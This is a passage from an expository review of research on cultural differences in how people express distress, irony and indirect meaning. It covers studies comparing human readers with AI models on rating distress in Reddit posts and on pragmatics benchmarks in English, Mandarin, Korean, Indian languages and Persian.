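The researchers also compared clinics where patients usually had their own doctor with clinics where they saw whoever was on duty. The odds that a depressed patient presented with only bodily symptoms were 1.8 times as high at the second kind. For example, if 60% of depressed patients presented this way to a doctor they knew, about 73% would do so with a stranger. This supports the idea that familiarity matters, but the two kinds of clinic were mostly in different countries, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the health system from that of culture.

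An earlier analysis of international primary-care data, *Somatic symptoms of distress*, found that at every site, patients with more bodily symptoms were more distressed. The overall correlation was 0.42, so the number of symptoms accounted for about 18% of the variation in distress. In both Manchester and Shanghai, a user with many aches is more likely than average to be distressed, but many people with aches are not distressed.

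Outside clinics, Chinese speakers may talk about emotions quite freely. In an anonymous survey reported in *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion*, Yik and Chen (2023) asked 152 students at a Hong Kong university to recall a recent illness and list up to ten words describing the experience. The students used about twice as many emotion words, such as "helpless" and "worried", as bodily ones, such as "tired" and "headache". Students from mainland China, who identified more strongly with Chinese culture than those from Hong Kong, used emotion words the most.

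Some of the students' words could describe either bodily or emotional distress. For example, *nanshou* can mean feeling physically ill or feeling miserable. If all the ambiguous words counted as bodily, the mainland students would still have used more emotional words than bodily ones (49% against 31%), but the Hong Kong students would not (38% against 42%). The study had no Western group, and its students were recalling an illness, not depression. It does show that these Chinese speakers had ample emotional vocabulary and were willing to use it when they had nothing to gain or lose.

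### Why someone might lead with the body

Stigma is an obvious possible explanation for the emphasis on bodily symptoms. In a Taiwanese survey from the 1980s, 1.5% of people had ever had major depression, compared with 2.9% to 19.0% elsewhere. *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group* reports that reviewers found this implausibly low and suspected that stigma had kept people from admitting to mental symptoms. If stigma is the reason, patients should emphasize bodily symptoms less when they answer in private, as they did on the Changsha questionnaire. Stigma fits less well with the fact that many Changsha patients told a stranger they were depressed, though the people it deterred most would never have come to the clinic.

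Patients may also mention the problems they think the doctor is there to treat. At a general clinic, a headache may seem like a better reason for an appointment than loneliness. This would explain why the WHO patients opened with bodily symptoms but acknowledged psychological ones when asked. It also suggests that the same person might tell a symptom-checking app about chest pain and a companionship app about a divorce.

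Yik and Chen's lists contradict the strong form of the vocabulary explanation, that Chinese lacks words for emotions. The weak form is that Chinese ties feelings to organs, as in an expression for fear that means "lift the heart, hang the gallbladder". *Cross-cultural differences in somatic awareness and interoceptive accuracy* (Ma-Kellams, 2014) describes a 2004 study by Tsai and colleagues in which Chinese Americans and European Americans all spoke English. The Chinese Americans who were less at home in American culture used more bodily words than the others did. The language they were speaking can't explain that difference, although they may have carried over habits from Chinese.

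Some people may pay more attention to their bodies than others. Ma-Kellams reports that East Asians and West Africans tend to emphasise bodily sensations more than European Americans do, but were less accurate at estimating their own heart rates. West Africans who watched a frightening film may have reported the racing heart they expected. Ma-Kellams calls this evidence tentative, and it comes from few studies. In the Changsha and Toronto data, part of the difference in reported bodily symptoms was associated with a habit of focusing on outside events more than on inner feelings. The groups did not differ significantly in difficulty identifying or describing feelings, so there is no reason to think the Chinese patients were unable to identify or describe theirs.

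The last explanation is that Western patients put unusual emphasis on psychological symptoms. Ryder's team favoured this in 2008 because the Canadians reported more psychological symptoms by every method, and the groups differed more on these than on bodily symptoms. Parker and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Dere and colleagues' findings narrow it, because the Canadians stood out more for hopelessness, a conclusion people draw about their future, than for sadness.

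This fits the data better than the original claim does, even allowing for how the Toronto patients reached their clinic. It also changes where errors are likely to come from. A model trained on Western patients' descriptions of depression may underestimate it in a user who mentions feeling low and being unable to sleep, but not hopelessness or self-criticism. Michael Bagby, who worked on the 2008 study, similarly warned Canadian doctors in a CTV News interview that East Asian patients may not fully meet North American criteria for depression.

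### Denying it when asked

People everywhere sometimes deny their suffering and sometimes just don't mention it, which is different. The anthropologist Vieda Skultans describes how Latvians tell a grieving person to "bury his suffering under a stone and step over it singing". *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain* argues that the British ideal of active, independent old age can make older people feel morally obliged to hide their pain. In one part of rural Nepal, by contrast, older people often spoke of back pain, but hardly any went to a clinic when one became available, because they considered the pain a natural part of getting old.

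The most serious denials concern suicide, and much of the evidence comes from English-speaking patients. In 2003 Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs reviewed the records of 76 American patients who had killed themselves in hospital or just after leaving it. The last time they were recorded discussing suicidal thoughts, 78% denied having them. Most showed severe anxiety or agitation in their final week. In 2019 McHugh and colleagues pooled 71 studies and found that only 41% of people who died by suicide had earlier reported suicidal thoughts.

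Some of these people answered "no" truthfully and may have become suicidal only later, since suicidal thoughts come and go and some of the studies followed people for years. To understand such answers, Julie Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 patients in Washington State who had attempted suicide within 60 days of answering "not at all" to a questionnaire item on thoughts of death or self-harm. Some said they had not been suicidal when they answered. Others said they had feared judgement, an overreaction or being sent to hospital against their will, and some said they would have been more open with a person who listened and seemed to care.

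An assistant that accepts a typed "no" as final will therefore miss English speakers too. Repeating the question doesn't help much, because people who fear the consequences of a "yes" will still fear them the second time. Telling them honestly what the assistant can and can't do with their answer might help more. The rest of the conversation is also evidence, and mounting agitation can be a reason for concern even after a denial.

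### The Cultural Formulation Interview

A clinician who doesn't know what a patient's headaches mean can ask the patient. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, includes 16 questions for this purpose, called the Cultural Formulation Interview. The interview is meant for any patient, not only immigrants or minorities.

The interviewer begins by asking what brought the person in and how they would describe the problem to family or friends, which can bring out a local term they would not have used with a doctor. The interviewer then asks what troubles them most, what they and the people close to them think is causing it, and what makes it better or worse. The interviewer also asks which parts of the person's background matter to the problem, letting them say whether religion, language or anything else is relevant. Later questions cover how they have coped, what help they have tried and what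 help they want now. Finally, the interviewer raises the possibility that doctor and patient may misunderstand each other.

Suppose a man from Changsha comes in with headaches. A doctor who relied on the East-West claim might decide that he is depressed, while one who had never heard of it might order a scan. In the interview, the man might say that his wife blames his job, that he worries most about being dismissed, and that the headaches stop on Sundays. The doctor would learn much more from these answers than from the man's nationality, though they wouldn't rule out depression or a physical cause.

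The main field trial tested the interview with 318 patients and 75 clinicians in Canada, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Peru and the United States. Lewis-Fernández and colleagues reported in 2017 that both groups found it acceptable and useful. Clinicians were less sure that it was practical, but their ratings rose after their first interview, and later interviews took less time. In an earlier study at the New York site, some clinicians complained of repetition and found the questions hard to use with severely ill patients.

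The field trial had no comparison group, so it shows that people liked the interview but not that it improved diagnosis or treatment. Some evidence on diagnosis comes from a Montreal consultation service that used an older version of the approach, together with interpreters and people who knew the patient's culture. Adeponle and colleagues reported in 2012 that 34 of 70 patients who arrived with a diagnosis of psychosis left without one, while 12 of the 253 others were given one. Nobody checked independently which diagnoses were right, but cultural information clearly changed the specialists' minds.

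All these patients had come to a psychiatric service and expected personal questions, unlike someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. Asking all 16 questions would drive most users away, but an assistant could still use one of them. If a user mentions headaches for the third time in a week, it could answer the medical question and then ask what bothers them most about the headaches. This lets the user choose whether to talk about the pain, missed work or their marriage.

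## Studies in which different groups read the same text

In the comparison of Malaysian Chinese and Australian outpatients, a different psychiatrist rated each group, so differences in the ratings could have come from the patients or the psychiatrists. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the same message to people from the writer's community and to outsiders, and asking both groups what it means. If their answers consistently differ, the readers are the cause. Researchers can also give the message to an AI assistant as another reader.

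### Faces and voices

Much of the early work on this question used photographs of faces. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) combined 97 studies in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*. People recognised emotions from other cultures at rates better than chance, but they did better with people from their own national, ethnic or regional group, a pattern called the in-group advantage. With posed photographs, people agreed on the emotion just under 80% of the time for faces from their own culture and 68% of the time for faces from other cultures, according to *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a page on the website How Emotions Are Made.

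The advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same country. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. If the same is true of text, a model that learned mostly from a majority's writing would have the same difficulty with text written by minorities.

Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, objected that most of these studies could not show an in-group advantage. Suppose Americans recognise the emotions in American faces better than Japanese people do. The Americans may understand American faces especially well, or they may be better at the test. Only results with Japanese faces can settle this, as these invented scores show.

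| Faces | American judges | Japanese judges |
|---|---|---|
| American | 80% | 70% |
| Japanese, if there is an in-group advantage | 70% | 80% |
| Japanese, if Americans are just better at the test | 80% | 70% |

Only 21 of the 97 studies had a balanced design, in which every group judged its own faces and the other group's. Matsumoto also wanted the expressions to be physically identical. He and Paul Ekman had taken about 5,000 photographs and kept 56, in which Japanese and white people moved the same facial muscles to the same degree. There was no sign of an in-group advantage when 41 Americans and 44 Japanese people judged these photographs. The Americans were more accurate with both sets of faces for every emotion except happiness, where the groups did equally well.

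Matsumoto was right about balanced designs, and the point applies equally to texts. His demand for identical expressions is harder to accept. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* gives two possible causes of the advantage: people may try harder with their own group, or each group may have a "dialect" of slightly different expressions. Photographs that Matsumoto and Ekman chose for identical muscle movements contain no dialect, so they can't be used to test the second explanation. A study of text would have the same problem if it tested readers only on messages that say "I am sad."

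People may recognize emotion better in their own group because they know its dialect or because they try harder. The cause matters for AI, because more text from a community could teach a model its dialect, whereas trying harder for one's own group is a human habit. Motivation probably plays some part, because *Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions* (2025) cites experiments that found the advantage even between groups that share a culture and a language.

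Newer results are mixed. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, a balanced study from 2025, Dutch and Chinese participants judged moving faces, both posed and spontaneous. Neither kind produced a mutual in-group advantage. One group was more accurate with both groups' faces, and one group's faces were easier for both groups to judge. In a 2018 Canadian study by Reyes and colleagues, South Asian and white participants were likewise both more accurate with South Asian expressions. However, *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, by Laukka and Elfenbein, combined 37 studies of voices and did find an in-group advantage. The 12-point gap for photographs is therefore a poor guide to how much outsiders misread in general.

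### Irony

Irony is a useful test for written text because a reader who misses it may take the opposite of what the writer meant. Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *EPIC*, collected 3,000 exchanges from Reddit and Twitter, each a post and a reply, with 600 each from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. They asked 74 people from those countries whether the replies were ironic. About five people judged each exchange, and everyone read exchanges from all five countries.

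At least one reader disagreed with the others on 2,010 of the 3,000 exchanges, and 31% of those with five or more judgements had at least two readers on each side. Readers disagreed more about replies on labour and science than about replies on health and the arts.

On average, Indian readers agreed with the majority somewhat less than Irish readers did (0.41 against 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a developer who keeps only the majority's answer represents Indian readers less well than Irish readers.

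To compare country with age and gender, Frenda and colleagues trained small language models on each group's answers and had them label the same texts. The models for men and women agreed on 85% of texts, those for different generations on 71% to 87%, and those for different countries on 88% to 97%. Country appears to matter least, but the oldest generation had only three readers, and the Australian and Indian models, which agreed most often, were both poor at detecting irony. Since most replies weren't ironic, these two models may have agreed by labelling nearly everything "not ironic", without having learned much about Australians or Indians.

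*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 18,778 exchanges in 25 national varieties of Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Its 506 readers called about a third of the replies ironic. The English part is almost exactly the size of EPIC and has the same number of readers, so it should not count as independent evidence.

The researchers measured how far each exchange divided readers along group lines:

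P = (1/k) × Σ a(g) × (1 − a(all))

Here k is the number of groups, the sum covers all the groups, a(g) is the agreement within group g, and a(all) is the agreement among all the readers. Agreement runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. In one exchange, the writer of the post cursed Zeus for making them mortal, and somebody replied by cursing Zeus too. Two men called the reply ironic and two women didn't. Each group was unanimous, but the four readers together split evenly, so P = ½ × (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 1. If all four had agreed, P would have been 0.

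Small groups sometimes agree by chance, so the researchers also calculated P for random groups of the same sizes. The table shows the percentage by which the average P for real groups exceeded that for random groups, in the languages with nationality figures.

| Language | Gender | Generation | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.4% | 16.9% | 4.1% |
| French | 13.7% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| German | 13.5% | 12.1% | 3.7% |
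| Portuguese | 7.7% | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Spanish | 7.0% | 12.3% | 4.0% |

Readers differed less by nationality than by age or gender in English, German and Spanish, but more by nationality in French. All these effects are small. For nationality in English, for example, the averages were 0.26 for real groups and 0.25 for random ones.

Casola and colleagues also asked whether readers differ most from others when they identify irony in texts from their own country. Indian readers fit this pattern, scoring 0.50 on Indian texts and 0.35 to 0.39 on the other English varieties. The researchers conclude that cultural background affects readers' sensitivity to irony in certain varieties. But only six of the 17 nationalities scored highest on texts from their own country, and about five would do so by chance. British and Australian readers also scored highest on Indian texts, so part of the effect may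 come from the material rather than from a match between reader and writer, as with the South Asian faces in Canada.

The corpus can't show whether Arabic and Dutch speakers read irony differently, because only Arabic speakers judged the Arabic texts and only Dutch speakers judged the Dutch ones. The number of readers also varied, from 2 to 21 per exchange, according to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition that reused the data.

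Age deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of culture. In seven of the eight languages that Casola and colleagues compared, an early version of ChatGPT agreed more with younger readers than with older ones about what was ironic. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) found a similar problem with a much later model. It used people's ratings of how polite an email or how offensive a Reddit comment seemed, and the largest differences were between age groups. Two readers aged 18 to 24 gave the comment "Still not as scary as autism" the highest offensiveness score, while most readers over 45 gave it the lowest.

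GPT-5.2's estimates were least accurate for readers over 50. Even when the model was told to answer as a person of that age, its estimate of how offensive these readers found the comments was still off by 28 percentage points. An assistant carefully adapted to a country could therefore still misjudge what its older users mean.

### Distress in six online communities

*Whose Assessment of Distress?*, unlike the two irony corpora, deals with distress. Aquilina, Li and Lin collected 9,587 judgements of 1,198 Reddit posts from 321 adults in the United States. The posts came from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. At least four members of the relevant group and four outsiders rated each post. The outsiders saw only the text. The group members also knew which forum it came from, and those who didn't already use that forum spent five to ten minutes browsing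 it.

Readers rated each post as showing no distress, mild distress or "moderate+" distress. Mild meant a bad feeling with no stated effect on daily life, or with signs of coping. Moderate+ meant that the feeling disrupted daily life or that the writer was hopeless or suicidal. Readers who saw any distress also judged whether the writer was seeking support. The researchers combined each group's ratings into one label per post, giving less weight to inconsistent raters.

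In-group readers and outsiders saw distress almost equally often, in 77.2% and 77.1% of their judgements. In-group readers matched their community's label 82.3% of the time, and outsiders matched it 80.5% of the time. After adjustment for differences between posts and between readers, in-group readers' odds of matching the label were 1.18 times those of outsiders (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.39). An odds ratio of 1.18 would raise a match rate of 80.5% to about 83%. In-group readers had no such advantage in judging whether writers wanted support.

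The effect was small partly because the researchers chose four-fifths of the posts using keywords and a language model, which favoured distress that anybody could recognise. They drew the other 240 posts at random, and the differences there were larger. The in-group odds ratio for matching the community's label rose to 1.32. Fathers' odds of seeing distress in posts from the fathers' forum were about seven times those of outsiders, although the confidence interval ran from 2.4 to 22. Non-binary readers' odds of matching their community's label were about three times those of outsiders. Neither result was statistically reliable in the full set of posts, so it is hard to say which communities outsiders misread most.

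Veterans differed from outsiders in the opposite direction. In the randomly drawn posts from the veterans' forum, when readers saw distress, outsiders thought the writer was seeking support 86.3% of the time and veterans 62.7%. These figures come from at most 40 posts, and the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. But it fits what researchers have found about self-reliance in the military. A veteran may describe a hard week to people who will understand, without asking them to do anything about it.

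The researchers also studied 60 posts on which the groups disagreed. In one, a pregnant woman joked that her baby was about to burst out of her as in the film *Alien*. Mothers rated the post moderate+, while outsiders saw no distress. In another, a veteran wrote that fireworks brought on a feeling of losing touch with reality. Outsiders rated this moderate+, but veterans, who knew how common the experience is, rated it mild. Measured against the in-group labels, the outsiders' combined labels were too high on 18% of posts in the full set and too low on 19%.

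Treating the in-group label as correct is a big assumption, because nobody asked the writers how they felt. The label is good evidence of how the writer's community would understand a post, but the whole community could be wrong. For example, a community that sees a symptom every July may be right that it will pass, or may have grown too used to it to take it seriously.

The study also doesn't show whether in-group readers did better because of who they were or because of what they knew. In-group readers who were new to a forum matched its label nearly as often as regular users did (82.1% against 82.6%), so long experience of the forum added little. Their advantage may have come from being fathers, say, or from knowing that a father had probably written the post. To find out, researchers would have to tell some outsiders the source and hide it from some in-group readers. Since all the readers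 were English-speaking Americans, the results also don't show how much an American would misread a post from Harare or Seoul.

### How models rated the same posts

Aquilina and colleagues gave the posts to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to three leading commercial models. The table shows how often some of these models rated distress higher or lower than in-group readers did. It includes the version of each open-weight family that was trained to reason before answering, and GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

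| Model | Too high, all posts | Too low, all posts | Too high, random posts | Too low, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (open-weight) | 42.5% | 3.8% | 38.4% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 3 (open-weight) | 33.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | 23.2% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% | 6.3% | 30.0% |

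The open-weight models mostly raised false alarms. When in-group readers saw no distress or only mild distress, these models gave the right label just 31% to 44% of the time, and their errors were usually ratings that were too high. On the randomly drawn posts, their accuracy rose to 54%. Rating a mild post as moderate+ is a less serious error than labeling somebody who is fine as distressed.

GPT-5 often made both kinds of error, although it looks balanced in the table. It reported distress in about half of the posts where in-group readers saw none, and it underrated 39% of the posts they rated moderate or higher. Longer reasoning raised the share of underrated posts to 47% without reducing the false alarms. Claude Opus 4 reported distress in only 21.5% of the posts where in-group readers saw none, but overall it tended to underrate distress.

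These errors differ from those of human outsiders, who erred about equally in both directions. When outsiders had rated a post too high, the open-weight models also did so 64% to 88% of the time, but when outsiders had rated a post too low, the models did so only 13% to 41% of the time. This is evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which a model misses veiled distress because it reads as an outsider would.

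The models still did reasonably well by human standards. GPT-5 scored 0.615 and the typical in-group reader 0.567 on a measure that gives equal weight to the three levels of distress, where 1 is perfect. All these models predate late 2026, and their errors differed so much between developers that they are a poor guide to what current models do.

To reduce errors, the researchers told the open-weight models which forum a post came from, asked them to judge it as a member would, and showed them examples that members had labelled. False alarms fell in all six communities, but misses rose. On the women's forum, the share of posts that models rated too low rose from 8% to 17%. On the men's forum, false alarms fell from 27% to 24% but misses rose from 12% to 18%, so the models made more errors in total.

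Without added context, one model rated a veteran's post with self-harm language moderate+, higher than the veterans' own label. When given the context, the same model matched the post to an example about benefits procedures and treated it as a routine question about benefits, so its rating went from too high to too low.

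## Tests of whether models understand indirect speech and irony

When a model underrates the distress in a post, it may have misunderstood the words, or it may have understood them and misjudged how serious the situation was. Researchers isolate the first problem with short test items that each depend on one inference. In an English example, Mark asks his mother what she thinks of his new girlfriend, and she replies, "This young lady is 100% polyester." The model chooses her meaning from five options:

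- The girlfriend wore polyester clothes.
- The girlfriend's behaviour was not very natural.
- The girlfriend made a good impression.
- The girlfriend has a beautiful smile.
- The girlfriend is made of polyester.

The second option is correct. The last is a literal distractor, a wrong answer that takes the words at face value. The wrong options represent different mistakes, so researchers can see how a model went wrong as well as how often.

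A test that contains only indirect or ironic remarks can detect a model that reads too literally, but not one that finds hidden meanings in plain remarks. The test also needs remarks that are meant literally.

### Translating a test

The polyester item comes from PragMega, an English test written by psychologists. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2026) describes adapting parts of the test into Slovene. The polyester remark did not translate, so the mother instead says the girlfriend is playing "blind mice", meaning she is not being sincere. The wrong answer options had to change too, and one is now that the girlfriend is blind. A joke about a French mime who "went quietly" became one about two sacked clowns, because the Slovene word for "quietly" lacks the second meaning the joke needs.

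A careless translation can lower a model's score even if the model knows the language well. The researchers adapted a second test, which others had translated from Korean into English. In one item, Emily, who lives in the Middle East, spends her summer vacation at an American forest resort and tells a friend, "It was so green." The intended answer seems to be that she didn't enjoy it, but an English speaker could easily take it as praise. Some of the English items were so unclear that the translators had to consult versions in other languages to work out what the speaker meant.

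GPT-5 scored 99% on the Slovene items from PragMega but 81% on those from the Korean test. Slovene speakers averaged about 85% on the Korean-derived items, so the model's lower score there was mostly due to harder items, not to its Slovene. When the literal reading was correct, GPT-5 scored 97% and people 95%. It fell furthest behind people when the speaker had said too little or too much, scoring 66% to their 81%.

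Even well-adapted items keep much of the original situation, and a model trained on the English version may have memorized the answer. Items that native speakers write from scratch are closer to how people in their community talk. But if a model scores lower in Tamil than in Hindi on such items, the Tamil items may simply be harder. Adapted items are therefore better for comparing languages, and native ones are better for finding conventions that a model misinterprets.

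### English and Mandarin

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, combined both approaches in a test of 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin. The constructed items are short scenarios like the polyester one, which the researchers took from PragMega and adapted into Mandarin. The dialogue items in each language consist of 718 brief exchanges, in which the model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no, and 60 items that use scenes from a sitcom, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Mandarin.

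The table gives average scores for five of the eight models.

| Model | Constructed, English | Constructed, Mandarin | Dialogue, English | Dialogue, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% | 89% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 82% | 56% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% | 47% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 38% | 40% | 34% |

Ten native speakers of each language also answered the sitcom items, which cover humour, irony and remarks that break a conversational rule to make a point. Gemini outscored them in five of the six combinations of language and topic, and was one point behind in the sixth. The scripts may have been in its training data, although the researchers changed the characters' names. Each combination has only 20 items, so one item is worth five points.

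Cao and colleagues grouped the models by where their developers work. The average score of the four models from English-speaking settings fell from 66% in English to 56% in Mandarin, while that of the four Chinese models rose from 67% to 71%. The three Llama models account for nearly all of the fall, dropping from an average of 57% to 44%, while Gemini, the fourth model in that group, lost less than a point. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training data was multilingual, which seems to explain the drop better than the developer's country does.

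When models went wrong, they usually chose the literal answer. Literal readings made up 79% of errors on the English constructed items and 66% on the Mandarin ones. In the Mandarin sitcom scenes involving irony, they made up 76% of the models' errors but only 15% of people's. These shares pool all eight models, so they mostly describe the weaker ones. Gemini made 3 of the 229 model errors on the irony scenes. The figure for people is based on only 20 errors, 3 of them literal.

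In other errors, models inferred the wrong hidden meaning or chose an answer that only shared a topic with the scene. Asking a model to consider what the speaker thought and intended before answering reduced the share of literal errors, while asking it to reason step by step slightly increased it. The first instruction raised Llama 3.3 70B's overall Mandarin score from 54% to 61% but slightly lowered Gemini's scores in both languages. Some literal errors also changed to other wrong answers instead of correct ones.

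### Korean requests and hints

Many researchers describe Korean as a high-context language, so Korean hints should be hard for models if the hypothesis is right. For *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 240 items in pairs that use the same sentence in two situations. In one pair, the sentence is "It's nice outside." A husband says it when his wife asks about the weather. In the other situation, she says it to him after he has spent the day on the sofa, to suggest that they go out.

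Pairing the situations shows whether a model favours one kind of reading. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had almost the same overall score, 71% and 72%, compared with 78% for 52 Korean adults. But GPT-4 scored 85% when the sentence was literal and only 58% when it was indirect. Claude 3 Opus scored 69% on literal sentences and 75% on indirect ones, and people scored 75% and 80%. GPT-4 was better than people at literal sentences and much worse at indirect ones, as would be expected from a model that strongly prefers literal readings. Most of the 12 models resembled GPT-4. All 12 date from 2023 or 2024, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

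Some answers in the key are questionable. In one item, a restaurant worker tells people queuing outside, "It's sold out." The correct answer is listed as a suggestion to eat elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models took the remark as information. If no native speaker gives the expected answer, the key is more likely to be wrong than the readers.

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with pictures. Each of its 102 items shows a scene and an indirect request, and the model picks the speaker's intention from four options. The requests have three levels of indirectness, from "Can you open the window?" through "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy".

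Gemini 3 answered 93% of the English items and 88% of the Korean ones correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 82% and 78%. Several smaller open-weight models did far worse in Korean than in English. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 76% to 52%. Averaged over all eight models, accuracy in English held up until the vaguest hints, where it fell to 45%, but in Korean it had already dropped to 58% at the middle level. The pattern was milder for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. In English, the two models averaged 100% at the middle level and 70% on the vaguest hints. In Korean, they averaged 100% at the first level, 86% at the middle level and 75% on the vaguest hints, where they did no worse than in English.

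The test has 45 English items and 57 Korean ones, and they describe different situations, so a few hard items could produce the gap between the languages. The pictures also mattered less than the researchers intended. When they swapped the pictures at random, Gemini 3 still answered 80% of the English items and 81% of the Korean ones correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It could apparently infer most of the intentions from the sentence and the answer options.

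### Four Indian languages

For *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, then tested five open-weight models on them. On items where the researchers could identify a wrong option that took the words literally, the models chose that option in 59% of their wrong answers, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Models misread several refusals and complaints of the kind an AI assistant would need to understand. In a Hindi item, a speaker answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try"). The intended meaning is a polite no, but models predicted that she would come. In a Malayalam item, a father exclaims that he can't even breathe in this house. He was expressing frustration, but all five models interpreted this as trouble breathing. An assistant that made this mistake would treat his complaint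 as a medical problem and miss whatever was wrong at home.

Models sometimes inferred the wrong implied meaning rather than reading a remark too literally. In one example, a Punjabi elder tells a younger relative that they look thin, which is a conventional way to show concern. All five models read it as mockery.

Gemma 4 31B, the best model overall, answered 86% of the multiple-choice items correctly. It beat two models more than three times its size, including one trained specifically on Indian languages. It did best in Malayalam, at about 98%, and worst in Tamil, at about 78%. These differences may not mean much, because one person wrote the items for each language and each topic had only about ten items per language. The expected answers may also reflect their writers' habits; for example, some people who say "I'll try" to an invitation do come.

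The researchers presented the items in Latin letters, which many South Asians use when typing informally. When they repeated the multiple-choice items in each language's own script, average accuracy rose from 71% to 77%. The gain varied widely, and some models did slightly worse. Still, a developer who tests an assistant only on Hindi or Malayalam in its native script may overestimate how well the assistant understands everyday messages.

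### Idioms in 18 languages

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models handled idioms better than plain sentences, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply read literally. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Each idiom is used figuratively in a sentence and a short dialogue. About 80% also appear in contexts where the words are literally true, as "spill the beans" would be in a sentence about a cook dropping beans.

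The researchers grouped the languages by how much digital text exists in them. The table gives scores for Chinese, Japanese and Russian, which have the most, and for the 12 with the least, including Persian, Tamil, Yoruba and Moroccan Arabic. A model that guessed would score 25%.

| Model | Most text, figurative | Most text, literal | Least text, figurative | Least text, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
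| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 40% | 95% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 35% | 87% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 44% | 76% | 53% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79% | 67% | 36% | 60% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 recognised almost every figurative use in the first group but usually failed when the speaker meant the words literally. Models that favoured the figurative meaning when they were given an idiom without context were generally better at figurative uses, and Gemini favoured it most strongly. These models seem to rely on an idiom's usual meaning and give too little weight to the surrounding sentence. Mixtral did not favour the figurative meaning and did better on literal uses, but it recognised few of the idioms in the second group.

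Part of the problem lies in the test, because the researchers wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, and some literal options did not match the separate sentences, especially in Japanese. But flawed options can't explain the whole gap between people and models, since Russian speakers got 99% of a sample right and the better of the two commercial models got 65%. Across nine languages, people averaged 94% and the best commercial model for each language averaged 81%.

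This matters for distress because many idioms of distress mention the body. A model that has learned to read "a heavy heart" as sadness could overlook a user's real chest pain. This error would be the opposite of the one the hypothesis predicts, but the test doesn't include such cases.

Smaller models often couldn't identify what the idioms meant. When the researchers asked for the figurative meaning without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93% right in the second group of languages and Qwen3 4B got 24%, about the same as guessing. Context helped in these languages, where models could identify fewer of the idioms' meanings, and average accuracy was 47% on single sentences and 54% on dialogues.

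### Replying with *taarof*

Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can identify a meaning. TaarofBench, which Gohari Sadr and colleagues built to test Persian ritual politeness, also requires the model to respond appropriately. It has 450 role-play scenarios, and 70% of them call for *taarof*. A second model, GPT-4, compares each reply with the expected behaviour. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50.

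The five models gave the expected reply in 34% to 42% of scenarios that called for *taarof*, compared with 82% for native Persian speakers and 42% for non-Iranians. The models did so in 76% to 93% of scenarios where *taarof* was out of place, but these higher scores are weak evidence of understanding, since a model with no knowledge of *taarof* would also do well there by always answering directly.

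Only about a quarter of the *taarof* cases test whether the model recognises someone else's ritual phrase. In the rest, the model has to begin or continue the ritual itself, for instance by insisting on paying. A model could correctly identify that a taxi driver expects payment and still fail to insist when playing the passenger. The low scores therefore combine failures of knowledge, recognition and action.

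An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian norm. Replies typically failed by accepting an offer at once or asking for something directly. A developer who checked only whether replies sounded polite would miss these mistakes.

Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37% to 69% on those where *taarof* was expected. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, and the two smaller models 11 to 13. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios made little difference to the three larger models' scores. For these models, the language was a much stronger cue than the country's name, unlike in the pumpkin example, where naming Japan produced the right answer.

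The larger models had thus learned more about *taarof* than their English replies suggested. *TARAZ* (2026), which describes another Persian benchmark, cites these gains to argue that English-only tests do not show what a model understands in Persian. But a model that practised *taarof* whenever it was prompted in Persian would also score higher on these scenarios, so the gains can't establish that the larger models had learned when the custom applies.

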